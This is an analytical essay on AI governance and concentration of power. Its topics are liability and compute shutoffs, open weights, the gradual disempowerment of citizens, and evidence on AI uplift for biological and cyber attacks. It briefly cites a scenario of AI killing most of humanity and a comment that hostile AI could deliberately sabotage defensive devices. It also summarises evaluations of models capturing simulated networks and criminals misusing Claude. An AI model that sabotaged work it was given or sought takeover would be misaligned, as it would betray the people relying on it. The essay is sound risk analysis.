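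Buterin developed his answer for more dangerous technology after AI safety researchers objected that defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might arrive in only a few years. He prefers liability because it doesn't depend on guesses about future technology. Courts could hold users responsible for harm, along with the companies that build models or offer them as a service. He would also consider making the owners of hijacked equipment liable, which would give laboratories and cloud companies a strong reason to secure their machines. But liability has the same weaknesses as other punishments, and no one could pay enough in damages to compensate for a million deaths.

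If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or none, which meets one of his objections to ordinary safety rules, that states usually exempt their militaries. However, any one of the bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by withholding its signature, so the plan would give each body a lot of the central power it is supposed to avoid.

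Buterin admits that both measures are temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. In the long run he relies on defence, even against a superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, humanity survives if developers slow down, but if they keep racing, AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that a world able to cure cancer and ageing by 2029 would also have wearable devices that print and inject treatments for new infections.

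In the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says he would agree if a superintelligence on humanity's side were competing with the hostile ones. If every superintelligence were hostile, nobody trustworthy would be building the devices. Another commenter adds that the AI systems could deliberately build them badly. These objections matter much less when the attacker is a person with an ordinary model, because defenders would have models at least as good.

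*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) raises a problem that applies to human attackers too. In 2026 even a leading biologist couldn't make an airborne virus that killed everyone it infected, because nobody knew enough biology. Research that speeds up medicine in general will bring that knowledge closer. Buterin's best reply is that many of his defences don't depend on advanced biology. An air filter removes virus-carrying particles whether or not the virus is known, and a city can install filters now. They would help against most attacks, but only if enough buildings had them before the first serious one.

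### Spreading AI's power widely

A broader liberal argument is that no company or government should control the most powerful AI. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, compares today's data centres to the mainframe computers of the 1960s. Many on the American left hated those machines, and Californian hobbyists helped replace them with personal computers. AI is instead moving toward larger and more expensive machines, so the researcher thinks power will probably concentrate unless people deliberately prevent it.

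In the post, the researcher accepts that AI is dangerous but points to cases in which governments took away freedom in response to real threats. Soviet spies did operate in the United States when Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists, and the NSA did face terrorists when Snowden worked there. The researcher thinks, in hindsight, that neither response was worth the loss of liberty. He favours safeguards that people can test, and thinks that trying for perfect safety would fail and still take away people's freedom.

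Supporters of this view disagree about what should be widely shared. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the biological danger seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a well-funded research commons that could compete with the leading companies. Companies that signed a letter in July 2026 go further in defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, with OpenAI joining later. The signatories argue that closed models aren't automatically safe, because they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

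A closed model might leak, but an open one is certain to reach everybody. Its developer can't withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place, even if it can help make a pandemic virus. The historical comparison is also weaker here, because neither the spies nor the terrorists could have killed a billion people on their own. A liberal can answer that spreading power doesn't require releasing every AI capability. Most people could use very capable AI for work and study without detailed help in virology, and citizens could share political control of a dangerous system without each having a copy. A liberal who argues this way gives up unrestricted open weights for models that could help make a pandemic virus, but keeps most of the liberal argument.

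### The case against binding rules

The Trump administration and many market liberals object to binding rules mainly because they think the rules would harm competition and America's lead over China. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, later accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks has since compared Amodei's proposals to the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

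Rules can protect incumbents by imposing fixed costs. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25 per cent. Legislators can exempt small companies, but the exemption may become outdated. Buterin notes that a Californian bill of 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on the final training run of a model that performed nearly as well as the best, so a rule with that cost threshold would have missed it.

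Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, objects to slow approval. In a passage that Willison reposted in June 2026, he says companies recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts six months, a two-month review takes away a third of it. Ball also says that investors are building data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to almost the whole world, and that few would build them to serve a hundred approved customers. A review that delayed every American company equally would do less damage, since their leads over each other would stay the same, but they would lose ground to Chinese companies.

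*AI wars* (2026), a column in the Hindustan Times, suggests that established technology companies may want to slow AI to protect their businesses. It reports that large American companies use Chinese open-weight models to save money and keep their data away from American developers. If restrictions made American models scarcer or more expensive, more companies might switch to models that American rules don't cover.

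These are good reasons to write rules carefully, but they don't show that every rule is harmful. Kahn points out that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei, quoted in the newsletter post *taxi driver*, says people who equate regulation with capture underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". A published rule applies to companies whether or not the president likes them, and they can challenge it in court.

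The administration's conduct supports Amodei's point. Just Security, a law and policy site, says the administration's AI framework tries to discourage Congress from overseeing frontier development while overriding state laws. Yet in the same year, officials negotiated over the release of Fable 5 and restricted its export. With few binding rules, they used the informal influence that Leicht describes. Opponents of regulation may therefore get a government that still controls AI, with fewer limits on how it does so.

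In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026), Ball draws a similar conclusion from Mythos. He still opposes nationalisation, and doubts that a government project could employ the foreigners who make up up to half of the research staff at leading companies. He also opposes licensing, arguing that no single agency could understand all of AI's risks and that the agency's power would attract political pressure. But he thinks leaving AI alone is unlikely to work either, and wants private organisations to do much of the checking of developers' safety claims.

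Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), also look for measures that would be hard to abuse. They would target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and would avoid creating a regulator that someone could use to concentrate power in a few companies. They also want to improve the government's understanding of AI research and fund technologies that help society withstand attacks. A duty to report dangerous capabilities fits these aims more easily than a requirement to license every new model.

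Market liberals can respond to worries about a capability that could kill millions by pointing out that Anthropic voluntarily held Mythos back and helped other companies repair their software. The Hindustan Times column says Anthropic did so to limit its own liability. But this restraint worked because Anthropic was the first to build such a model and chose to wait. If the next company to build one wanted to publish it, a private auditor could warn everyone about the danger, but only a government could legally stop the release.

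## The view that states will lose their functions to companies and AI systems

A government can have the legal power to stop a release without really making the decision. Suppose an agency has to approve every frontier model, and each developer sends it 20,000 pages of test results. No official can read them all, so the agency uses an AI system to summarise them and recommend a decision. Officials nearly always accept the recommendation, because checking it would take months. The agency keeps its legal powers, but whoever controls the summary now has much of its real power.

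Several writers think companies and AI systems could take over functions across whole governments without anyone planning it, unlike in a coup. They disagree about who would gain. Some expect public functions to move to companies, while others expect the state to stay powerful but need its citizens less, and so have less reason to serve them.

### From single decisions to elections

Bullock and colleagues apply the narrow corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They examine AGI's effects on individual decisions, the structure of government agencies and democratic feedback.

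People who hold this view expect agencies to hand most decisions to AI because it would be cheaper, faster and often better. AI could also make these decisions more fairly. The US Internal Revenue Service automatically audits many people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for software with fixed rules. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could ignore trivial discrepancies and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI system for a bad decision, and if many agencies use the same model, one flaw can cause the same mistake in all of them.

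In a traditional welfare office, a caseworker meets applicants and has some freedom to make exceptions. Some agencies have already become what scholars call system-level bureaucracies, in which the people who design the agency's software effectively decide every case. So far this has worked mainly for routine tasks. AGI could extend it to tasks that need judgement, and then a few people at the top could direct a whole agency without persuading anyone below them.

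"Digital twins", AI models that predict how a particular citizen would vote, could change democratic feedback. A twin could answer thousands of policy questions that its owner has no time to study. Bullock and colleagues think it might be reasonable to use one as a proxy if it were right 99 per cent of the time, though they worry about manipulation and about what people lose by not taking part themselves. Random errors in the remaining 1 per cent of cases would mostly cancel out. But if one company made all the twins and their errors favoured the same side, moving 1 per cent of the votes would turn a 50.5 to 49.5 victory into a defeat.

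### Seeing more and enforcing more

A state can regulate only what it can see and measure. The political scientist James C. Scott called this "legibility", and governments create it through records such as birth registers and financial reports. AI could greatly increase legibility. For example, police now look at street camera footage after someone reports a crime, but AI could analyse the footage from every camera as it is recorded.

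AI also helps people hide. It could design financial structures that tax inspectors can't follow, or invent identities for people who don't exist. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might do more than any agency could track. Bullock and colleagues call the result a "legibility arms race". Electronic payments have already made the economy more visible and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, but Bitcoin gave criminals a new way to launder money, even though anyone can read its record of transactions.

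Better visibility also brings the problem of perfect enforcement. Legislators write many laws assuming that police will use discretion. Drivers in the United States often roll slowly through a stop sign when a junction is empty, which is illegal but rarely punished. In 2022 Tesla had to recall its "Full Self-Driving" software because it did the same thing. Bullock and colleagues say the software had picked up the habit from human drivers, but Tesla's recall filing describes a feature the company had built in, which worked only at low speed and when the car detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians. Their main point still holds. The regulator could see every car's behaviour at once, so it enforced the law with a strictness that would seem draconian if applied to people.

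Perfect enforcement may encourage legislators to fix bad laws, since nobody can ignore them any longer. Until that happens, citizens live under rules much harsher than anyone intended.

The same technology can therefore push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that adopts AI faster than everyone else may become a despotic Leviathan, and one that adopts it more slowly than companies, criminals and other groups may become an absent Leviathan. One country could have both problems. A repressive government might punish every minor offence by people who do not hide what they do, yet be unable to prevent mass harm by a group that uses AI to conceal its purchases of laboratory equipment.

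### Public functions in private hands

Samuel Hammond, a co-author of that paper, had earlier argued that AI would weaken liberal governments overall. His essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, borrows an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that companies exist because buying everything from outsiders involves transaction costs, the trouble of finding suppliers, bargaining with them and checking their work. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. In principle, people could negotiate with every factory whose smoke reaches them, but it is much easier for a government to tax the smoke. If AI agents nearly eliminated the transaction costs of bargaining and monitoring, people would need governments for fewer things.

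Easier monitoring has strengthened the state before. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905, when railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials and the federal bureaucracy grew. He expects a different result this time because private organisations adopt AI faster than governments and face fewer legal limits. If AI could reliably detect lies, the American constitution would still protect defendants from having to incriminate themselves, but private employers have no such constitutional duty. Federal law restricts lie-detector tests at work, but it would be hard to enforce if AI could detect lies from a hidden recording of someone's face.

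Hammond uses New York's taxis to illustrate how a function moves. A public commission used to control the trade by licensing taxis. Ride-hailing apps replaced much of this with customer ratings and automatic pricing, and the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. He thinks other functions could go the same way:

- AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so people take their disputes to private AI arbitrators that can read all the evidence in an afternoon.
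- AI accountants make tax returns so complicated that the government audits fewer of them and collects less money.
- Neighbourhoods buy drones and connect their doorbell cameras to a private face-recognition system.

In his scenario for 2040, the United States survives mainly as scattered private enclaves. Infrastructure companies have replaced governments in deciding who may deploy an AI system.

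The scenario is a forecast in which Hammond deliberately assumes that the American government hardly changes. But New York's government did change in 2018, when it limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. The city lost its old way of regulating taxis but could still regulate the companies that replaced them.

Private provision would also be a poor substitute for balanced control of biotechnology. Hammond imagines private cities that test their wastewater for engineered pathogens, which might warn residents early. But a virus made elsewhere could still get in, and no private city would have the authority to inspect every laboratory that might make one.

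### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats companies taking over public services as only part of the danger. It argues that states serve people partly because people vote, but perhaps even more because states need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments that wanted a productive economy and a willing army therefore had good reasons to build schools and extend political rights. AI could remove these reasons without any change to the constitution.

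Suppose a university costs a government $1 billion a year, and its graduates pay $1.5 billion more in tax because of their degrees. Even a finance minister who doesn't care about education will keep it open. If AI later does most of the graduates' work and their extra tax falls to $100 million, the government loses $900 million a year on the university. It may still survive because voters like it, but the government no longer has a financial reason to fund it.

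Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because it would save money, because a country that refused might fall behind its rivals, and because rulers would like officials that don't take bribes or form factions. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, the laws could become so complicated that citizens would need AI to find out what they were allowed to do.

They distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than before and have better public services, but they have less and less influence over the government. Most of them might not notice, or might think the trade-off worthwhile. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer protect even their basic interests. The state pursues its own survival and treats its citizens as a nuisance.

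In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base a similar argument on the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. A ruler who lives on oil money can neglect taxpayers and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago compares AGI to coal or oil because only very rich organisations can develop it and only a few would control it. On the Limitless Podcast, he said that governments and companies might lose their incentive to care about ordinary people, but that this didn't guarantee they would stop caring.

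Norway shows why that caution is sensible. It was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one, so a country's existing institutions matter a great deal. But Norway still needs people to work and pay taxes. No government has yet been able to manage without almost all of its population, so neither Norway nor the badly governed oil states can show for certain what would happen if one could.

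The state could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people depend on the state while the state depended less on them. Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, is a small example of this problem. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor vetoed about half of the payment. Alaskans had jobs and could vote against him, but people who lived entirely on such a payment would be in a weaker position, especially if the government had AI that could anticipate protests.

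Kulveit and colleagues also propose mandatory human oversight of important decisions and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because obeying any limit means giving up some benefit, which gives someone a reason to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Drago and Laine reject the idea that states will inevitably lose their functions to companies and AI systems. They want to make institutions more democratic, but they doubt that this would last on its own, so they also want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful. In The Intelligence Curse, they acknowledge that spreading this technology would also help people who want to do harm, and that fear of such people is a reason to centralise control.

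### Failures that stay out of sight

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives historical evidence and some statistics on how officials could lose control while still signing every decision. Chinese emperors had supreme authority but couldn't read every report. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, officials attached a draft reply to each report, and approving the draft was much easier than writing another one. Niu thinks AI systems that search for documents, rank them and draft decisions could acquire the same kind of influence, though they would have no ambitions of their own.

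If this happens, an efficient digital government may handle its failures internally, and the public may not hear of them. Niu looks for signs of this in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from press reports, lists at least one incident for a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable is a United Nations index of how extensive and sophisticated a government's online services are, measured a year earlier. The regression compares each country with itself over time and allows for a steady yearly trend.

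Across the 80 observations, a rise of 0.1 on an index that runs from 0 to 1 goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database lists any incident (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). With only ten countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one point, so the result is also compatible with no effect.

A second model excludes the countries where the outcome never changed, leaving 48 observations from six countries. In this model, the same rise in the index roughly halves the odds of a listed incident (coefficient −6.337, standard error 3.190). The result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but standard errors calculated from six countries are often too small. Niu finds no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per person.

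Even a precise estimate would establish little about hidden failures. The database measures publicity rather than harm, and it includes failures of private products, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which a government can hardly conceal by improving its online services. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer than 80 independent measurements. A steady trend also can't capture the sudden growth of press interest in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Governments with better online services may simply make fewer mistakes. Niu accepts that the data can't show whether failures went unreported or didn't happen, and calls the exercise a "plausibility probe".

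Two scandals that went on for years are better evidence that digital systems can delay the discovery of harm. The Dutch tax authority used software that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims. Officials could in theory review the cases it selected, but families found it almost impossible to escape the presumption of fraud. In Australia, the "Robodebt" scheme automatically issued debts to welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing.

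However, neither scheme needed advanced AI. Niu also goes too far in saying that the Australian software shielded the cabinet from reality. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had doubted the Australian scheme's legality before it began. Some of the people in charge had the information they needed and ignored it.

Niu's remedies would still help. An AI system that prepares a decision would have to record which documents it found and left out, and why. Important approvals would include a compulsory pause and a written case for the opposite decision. An official about to approve a frontier model would then see that the summary had omitted, for example, the three tests in which the model helped to design a virus. These steps would take time, and an agency already struggling with the pacing problem has little to spare.

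### Whether states can take their functions back

States have recovered power from private organisations before. The East India Company governed much of India and once had an army about twice the size of Britain's, but after the rebellion of 1857 the British government took over its territory and troops. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress transferred airport passenger screening from private contractors to a federal agency, although Hammond uses airports to illustrate the advantages of leaving security to private bodies. Hammond himself says a world without strong states would soon produce them again, because small jurisdictions would merge to defend themselves.

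These precedents make a permanent loss of power to companies less likely, but in several of them the state acted only after a disaster. A state also has to be able to run what it takes over. Britain could pay and command the Company's soldiers, but a government that seized an AI company might find that the best researchers had left and that none of its own officials could tell whether the models were working properly.

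Companies also depend on states, which can deny them electricity, land and the use of courts to enforce contracts. But Leicht argues that states increasingly depend on companies too. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies could do something like calling a national strike by cutting off a country's access to their AI. If a country's hospitals, banks and tax office all ran on one company's models, its government would be more reluctant to threaten that company.

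The United States and China can rely on this dependence more than other countries can, because the leading companies and many of their data centres are in those two countries. A small country that rents all its AI from abroad can do little to pressure its suppliers except stop buying from them. It could protect itself by using several suppliers or keeping an open-weight model in reserve, even if that model is somewhat worse.

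In a scenario he presents as unlikely but catastrophic, Carvalho expects governments and AI companies to grow together. He notes that states took control of factories mainly during major wars, whereas AI matters to national security all the time. Growing together would keep power from passing entirely to companies, but it wouldn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, because a state with full control of its AI companies might need its citizens even less than before.

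### Whether voters can keep control

Elections give citizens a way to respond. Bullock and colleagues point out that democracies adapted to industrialisation with social security and formal collective bargaining. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in 2021, although by then many families had been in debt for years. Voters can also protect people whose work the state doesn't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who have mostly stopped working and will never serve in the army, and politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote.

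The best reply is that earlier voters had other sources of power besides their votes. Factory workers could stop production by striking, and Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that industrial employment made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Carvalho says governments built welfare states to avert the threat of socialist revolution. Pensioners don't work, but they have working children, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. If AI did most of the work and much of the policing, people could still vote, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear from them.

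Nobody knows how much elections depend on that fear. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the influence people have because institutions need them is hard to measure, since every society has had it. They also report that labour's share of American national income has stayed at about 60 per cent for more than a century. A lasting fall in that share would be one of the clearest early signs that they are right. Until that happens, governments still need workers, and voters can strike for a guaranteed share of AI's profits or a right to have a person review decisions about them.

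## How much destructive power small groups are gaining

How strictly a government has to control AI and biotechnology depends partly on how much harm a few people could do without controls. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect small groups to gain the power to kill on an enormous scale. Kapoor and Narayanan think someone planning a biological attack will still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Researchers have started to test these expectations, usually by giving people or AI systems a harmless version of a dangerous task.

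### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Much of the early alarm came from written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored an average of 22 per cent on parts of it, novices using language models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. The novices seem to have got only part of the benefit the models could offer.

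A test score also doesn't show whether a beginner can keep cells alive in a dish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of practical laboratory skills. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only internet access. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

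For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Only one of the two groups could use language models. Staff taught participants safety but no methods, and the people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

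So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The models also seemed to help along the way, as the group using them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner.

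After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a lower chance of success because of bad advice, but it makes a huge benefit from these particular language models unlikely.

The trial removed several obstacles that an attacker would face. Participants didn't have to equip a laboratory or buy materials without arousing suspicion, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one process. But a determined attacker could practise for years.

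The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people beforehand, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the language-model group would complete the core tasks, and the virologists' median was 40 per cent. Only 17 virologists took part, so the comparison is rough, but experts may underestimate how hard their work is for a beginner.

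### What newer models might change

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026). Participants received some of them partway through. By mid-November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz was discussing Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in his newsletter *AI #195*, but nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial of any 2026 model.

Medicine has the same problem, and randomised trials, the most careful kind of study, are usually the most out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it doubles about five times in 21 months.

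The records of the 2025 trial suggest that better models would have helped more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at a task that participants planned at a computer before doing it by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing suitable materials, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the manual work might have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

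Many of the failures followed wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models were much worse at answering badly worded questions. This weakens the argument that a lack of hands-on skill was novices' main obstacle. But the 29 people with a workable plan may have been more able than the others, and a correct answer from a model doesn't show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory.

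Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so nobody should rely on attackers' inexperience for security. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But fewer than 7 per cent of that group completed the core sequence, so inexperience was still a considerable barrier in 2025.

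Some newer tests come closer to what a struggling novice needs. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 tasks in which an AI system has to interpret raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI lists areas where its models fall short. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tests no longer reveal much about progress, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. Novices would probably get more help now than in 2025, but neither study measures how much more.

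### Known weapons and novel ones

AI could help a beginner copy a known weapon or help an expert design a new one, and Anthropic assesses these dangers separately. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

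In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July. It later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) changes the company's threshold for novel weapons. The new definition may well be better, but changing the threshold makes it harder for outsiders to tell how close the models are getting to it.

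Outsiders have only partly checked these judgements. MCNAIR reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 using public evidence and pointed out that Anthropic depends on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat for every model, and a reviewer limited to public evidence can't examine results that a company withholds for safety.

The British government has better access. The AI Security Institute says in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that its staff assess chemical and biological dangers and share their findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. This gives governments a second opinion, but voters and other scientists can't see all of the findings.

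Small, specialised models may also help with novel designs. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, and experts made them in a professional laboratory. Still, a government that watched only the largest general-purpose models could miss this kind of progress. The AI Security Institute has therefore begun testing whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological tools whose developers have published only part of the method.

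Real misuse has so far involved people who were already skilled. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the users in the biological case were scientists. Experts may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. METR's post calls for trials with expert teams, but these trials would be much harder to run, partly because success at original research is difficult to define.

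### Attacks on computer networks

Researchers can study cyberattacks more directly, because an AI system can carry out every step itself. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network to test this. Capturing the network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. With the same amount of computing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. With ten times as much computing, Opus 4.6 completed about 16. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to capture the whole network, in three of ten attempts.

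The gain from extra computing matters for small groups because a gang without experts can pay for more of it. But nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The result therefore shows that AI can take over a small, poorly defended network, like those at many clinics and town councils. It is much weaker evidence that AI could take over the network of a bank with a full-time security team.

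Criminals have already used AI to do the work of a team. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand payment for keeping it secret. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, with the model doing most of the technical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude's reports sometimes included passwords that didn't work. Anthropic is the main source for both cases, and it can observe only activity on its own systems.

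Defenders use the same abilities. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The entries found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In April 2026 Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser repaired 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview.

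Legitimate researchers sometimes have to build an attack to prove that a flaw is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on Google's Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. A criminal group could have built the same attack and sold it.

### What limited earlier attackers

Two attacks from before modern AI show what such a group or person needs. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders wanted mass death, had thousands of members, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax. These attempts caused no known deaths, in at least one case because the anthrax strain was harmless. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

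Aum spent millions of dollars on a plant meant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. Members made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and the product was impure. Secrecy and police reluctance to investigate a registered religion helped the cult survive for years, but secrecy also kept the cult's scientists from asking outsiders for help.

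The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later said that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, one person with access to a government laboratory carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which a rich cult without that access had failed to do. The sender's aims seem to have been limited, since the letters warned readers about anthrax or told them to take penicillin. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so only people exposed to the powder fell ill.

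AI could help small groups most by making up for skills they lack. Aum's biologists could probably have learned from a current model why their anthrax made nobody ill. AI would help less with production, because someone still has to obtain equipment, handle dangerous material and keep a process working.

AI could make a small group's plans easier or harder to keep secret. A group that replaces some of its scientists with AI has fewer members who might talk to the police. But a commercial AI company can read suspicious requests and report them, as Anthropic's cases suggest, unless the group runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

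Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and very few can make a biological weapon. Until now an attack has needed someone who belongs to both groups, or an organisation like Aum that recruits from each. AI probably has the least effect on intent, but if it supplies the skill, people who have only the intent could eventually carry out an attack.

### Why software may be easier to defend than people

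The balance between attack and defence depends heavily on who gets a new ability first and how quickly defenders can act on it. Suppose an AI model can find 100 flaws in a program. If the program's developer uses the model first and repairs 95 of them, a criminal who later gets the same model has five left to exploit instead of 100. Giving defenders early access can therefore matter more than making a model slightly weaker.

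Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a software company can also send a repair to all its customers. Customers who don't install it are in the most danger, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw it fixes. But urgent repairs can themselves crash systems, and Mowshowitz writes that organisations blamed them for some computer failures in November 2026.

Protecting people against a new disease takes much longer than designing a vaccine for it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore speed up the stage that was already quickest. International health bodies have set a target of developing a vaccine against a new disease within 100 days.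 In that time, an outbreak that began with ten people and doubled every week would reach about 200,000 people.

Biological attackers have a harder job than hackers. A hacker can test an attack on a private copy of the target's software hundreds of times, while someone making a pathogen can't safely find out whether it spreads between people. A contagious disease might also kill the attacker's own family and supporters, which should deter most groups with political aims but might not deter an apocalyptic cult.

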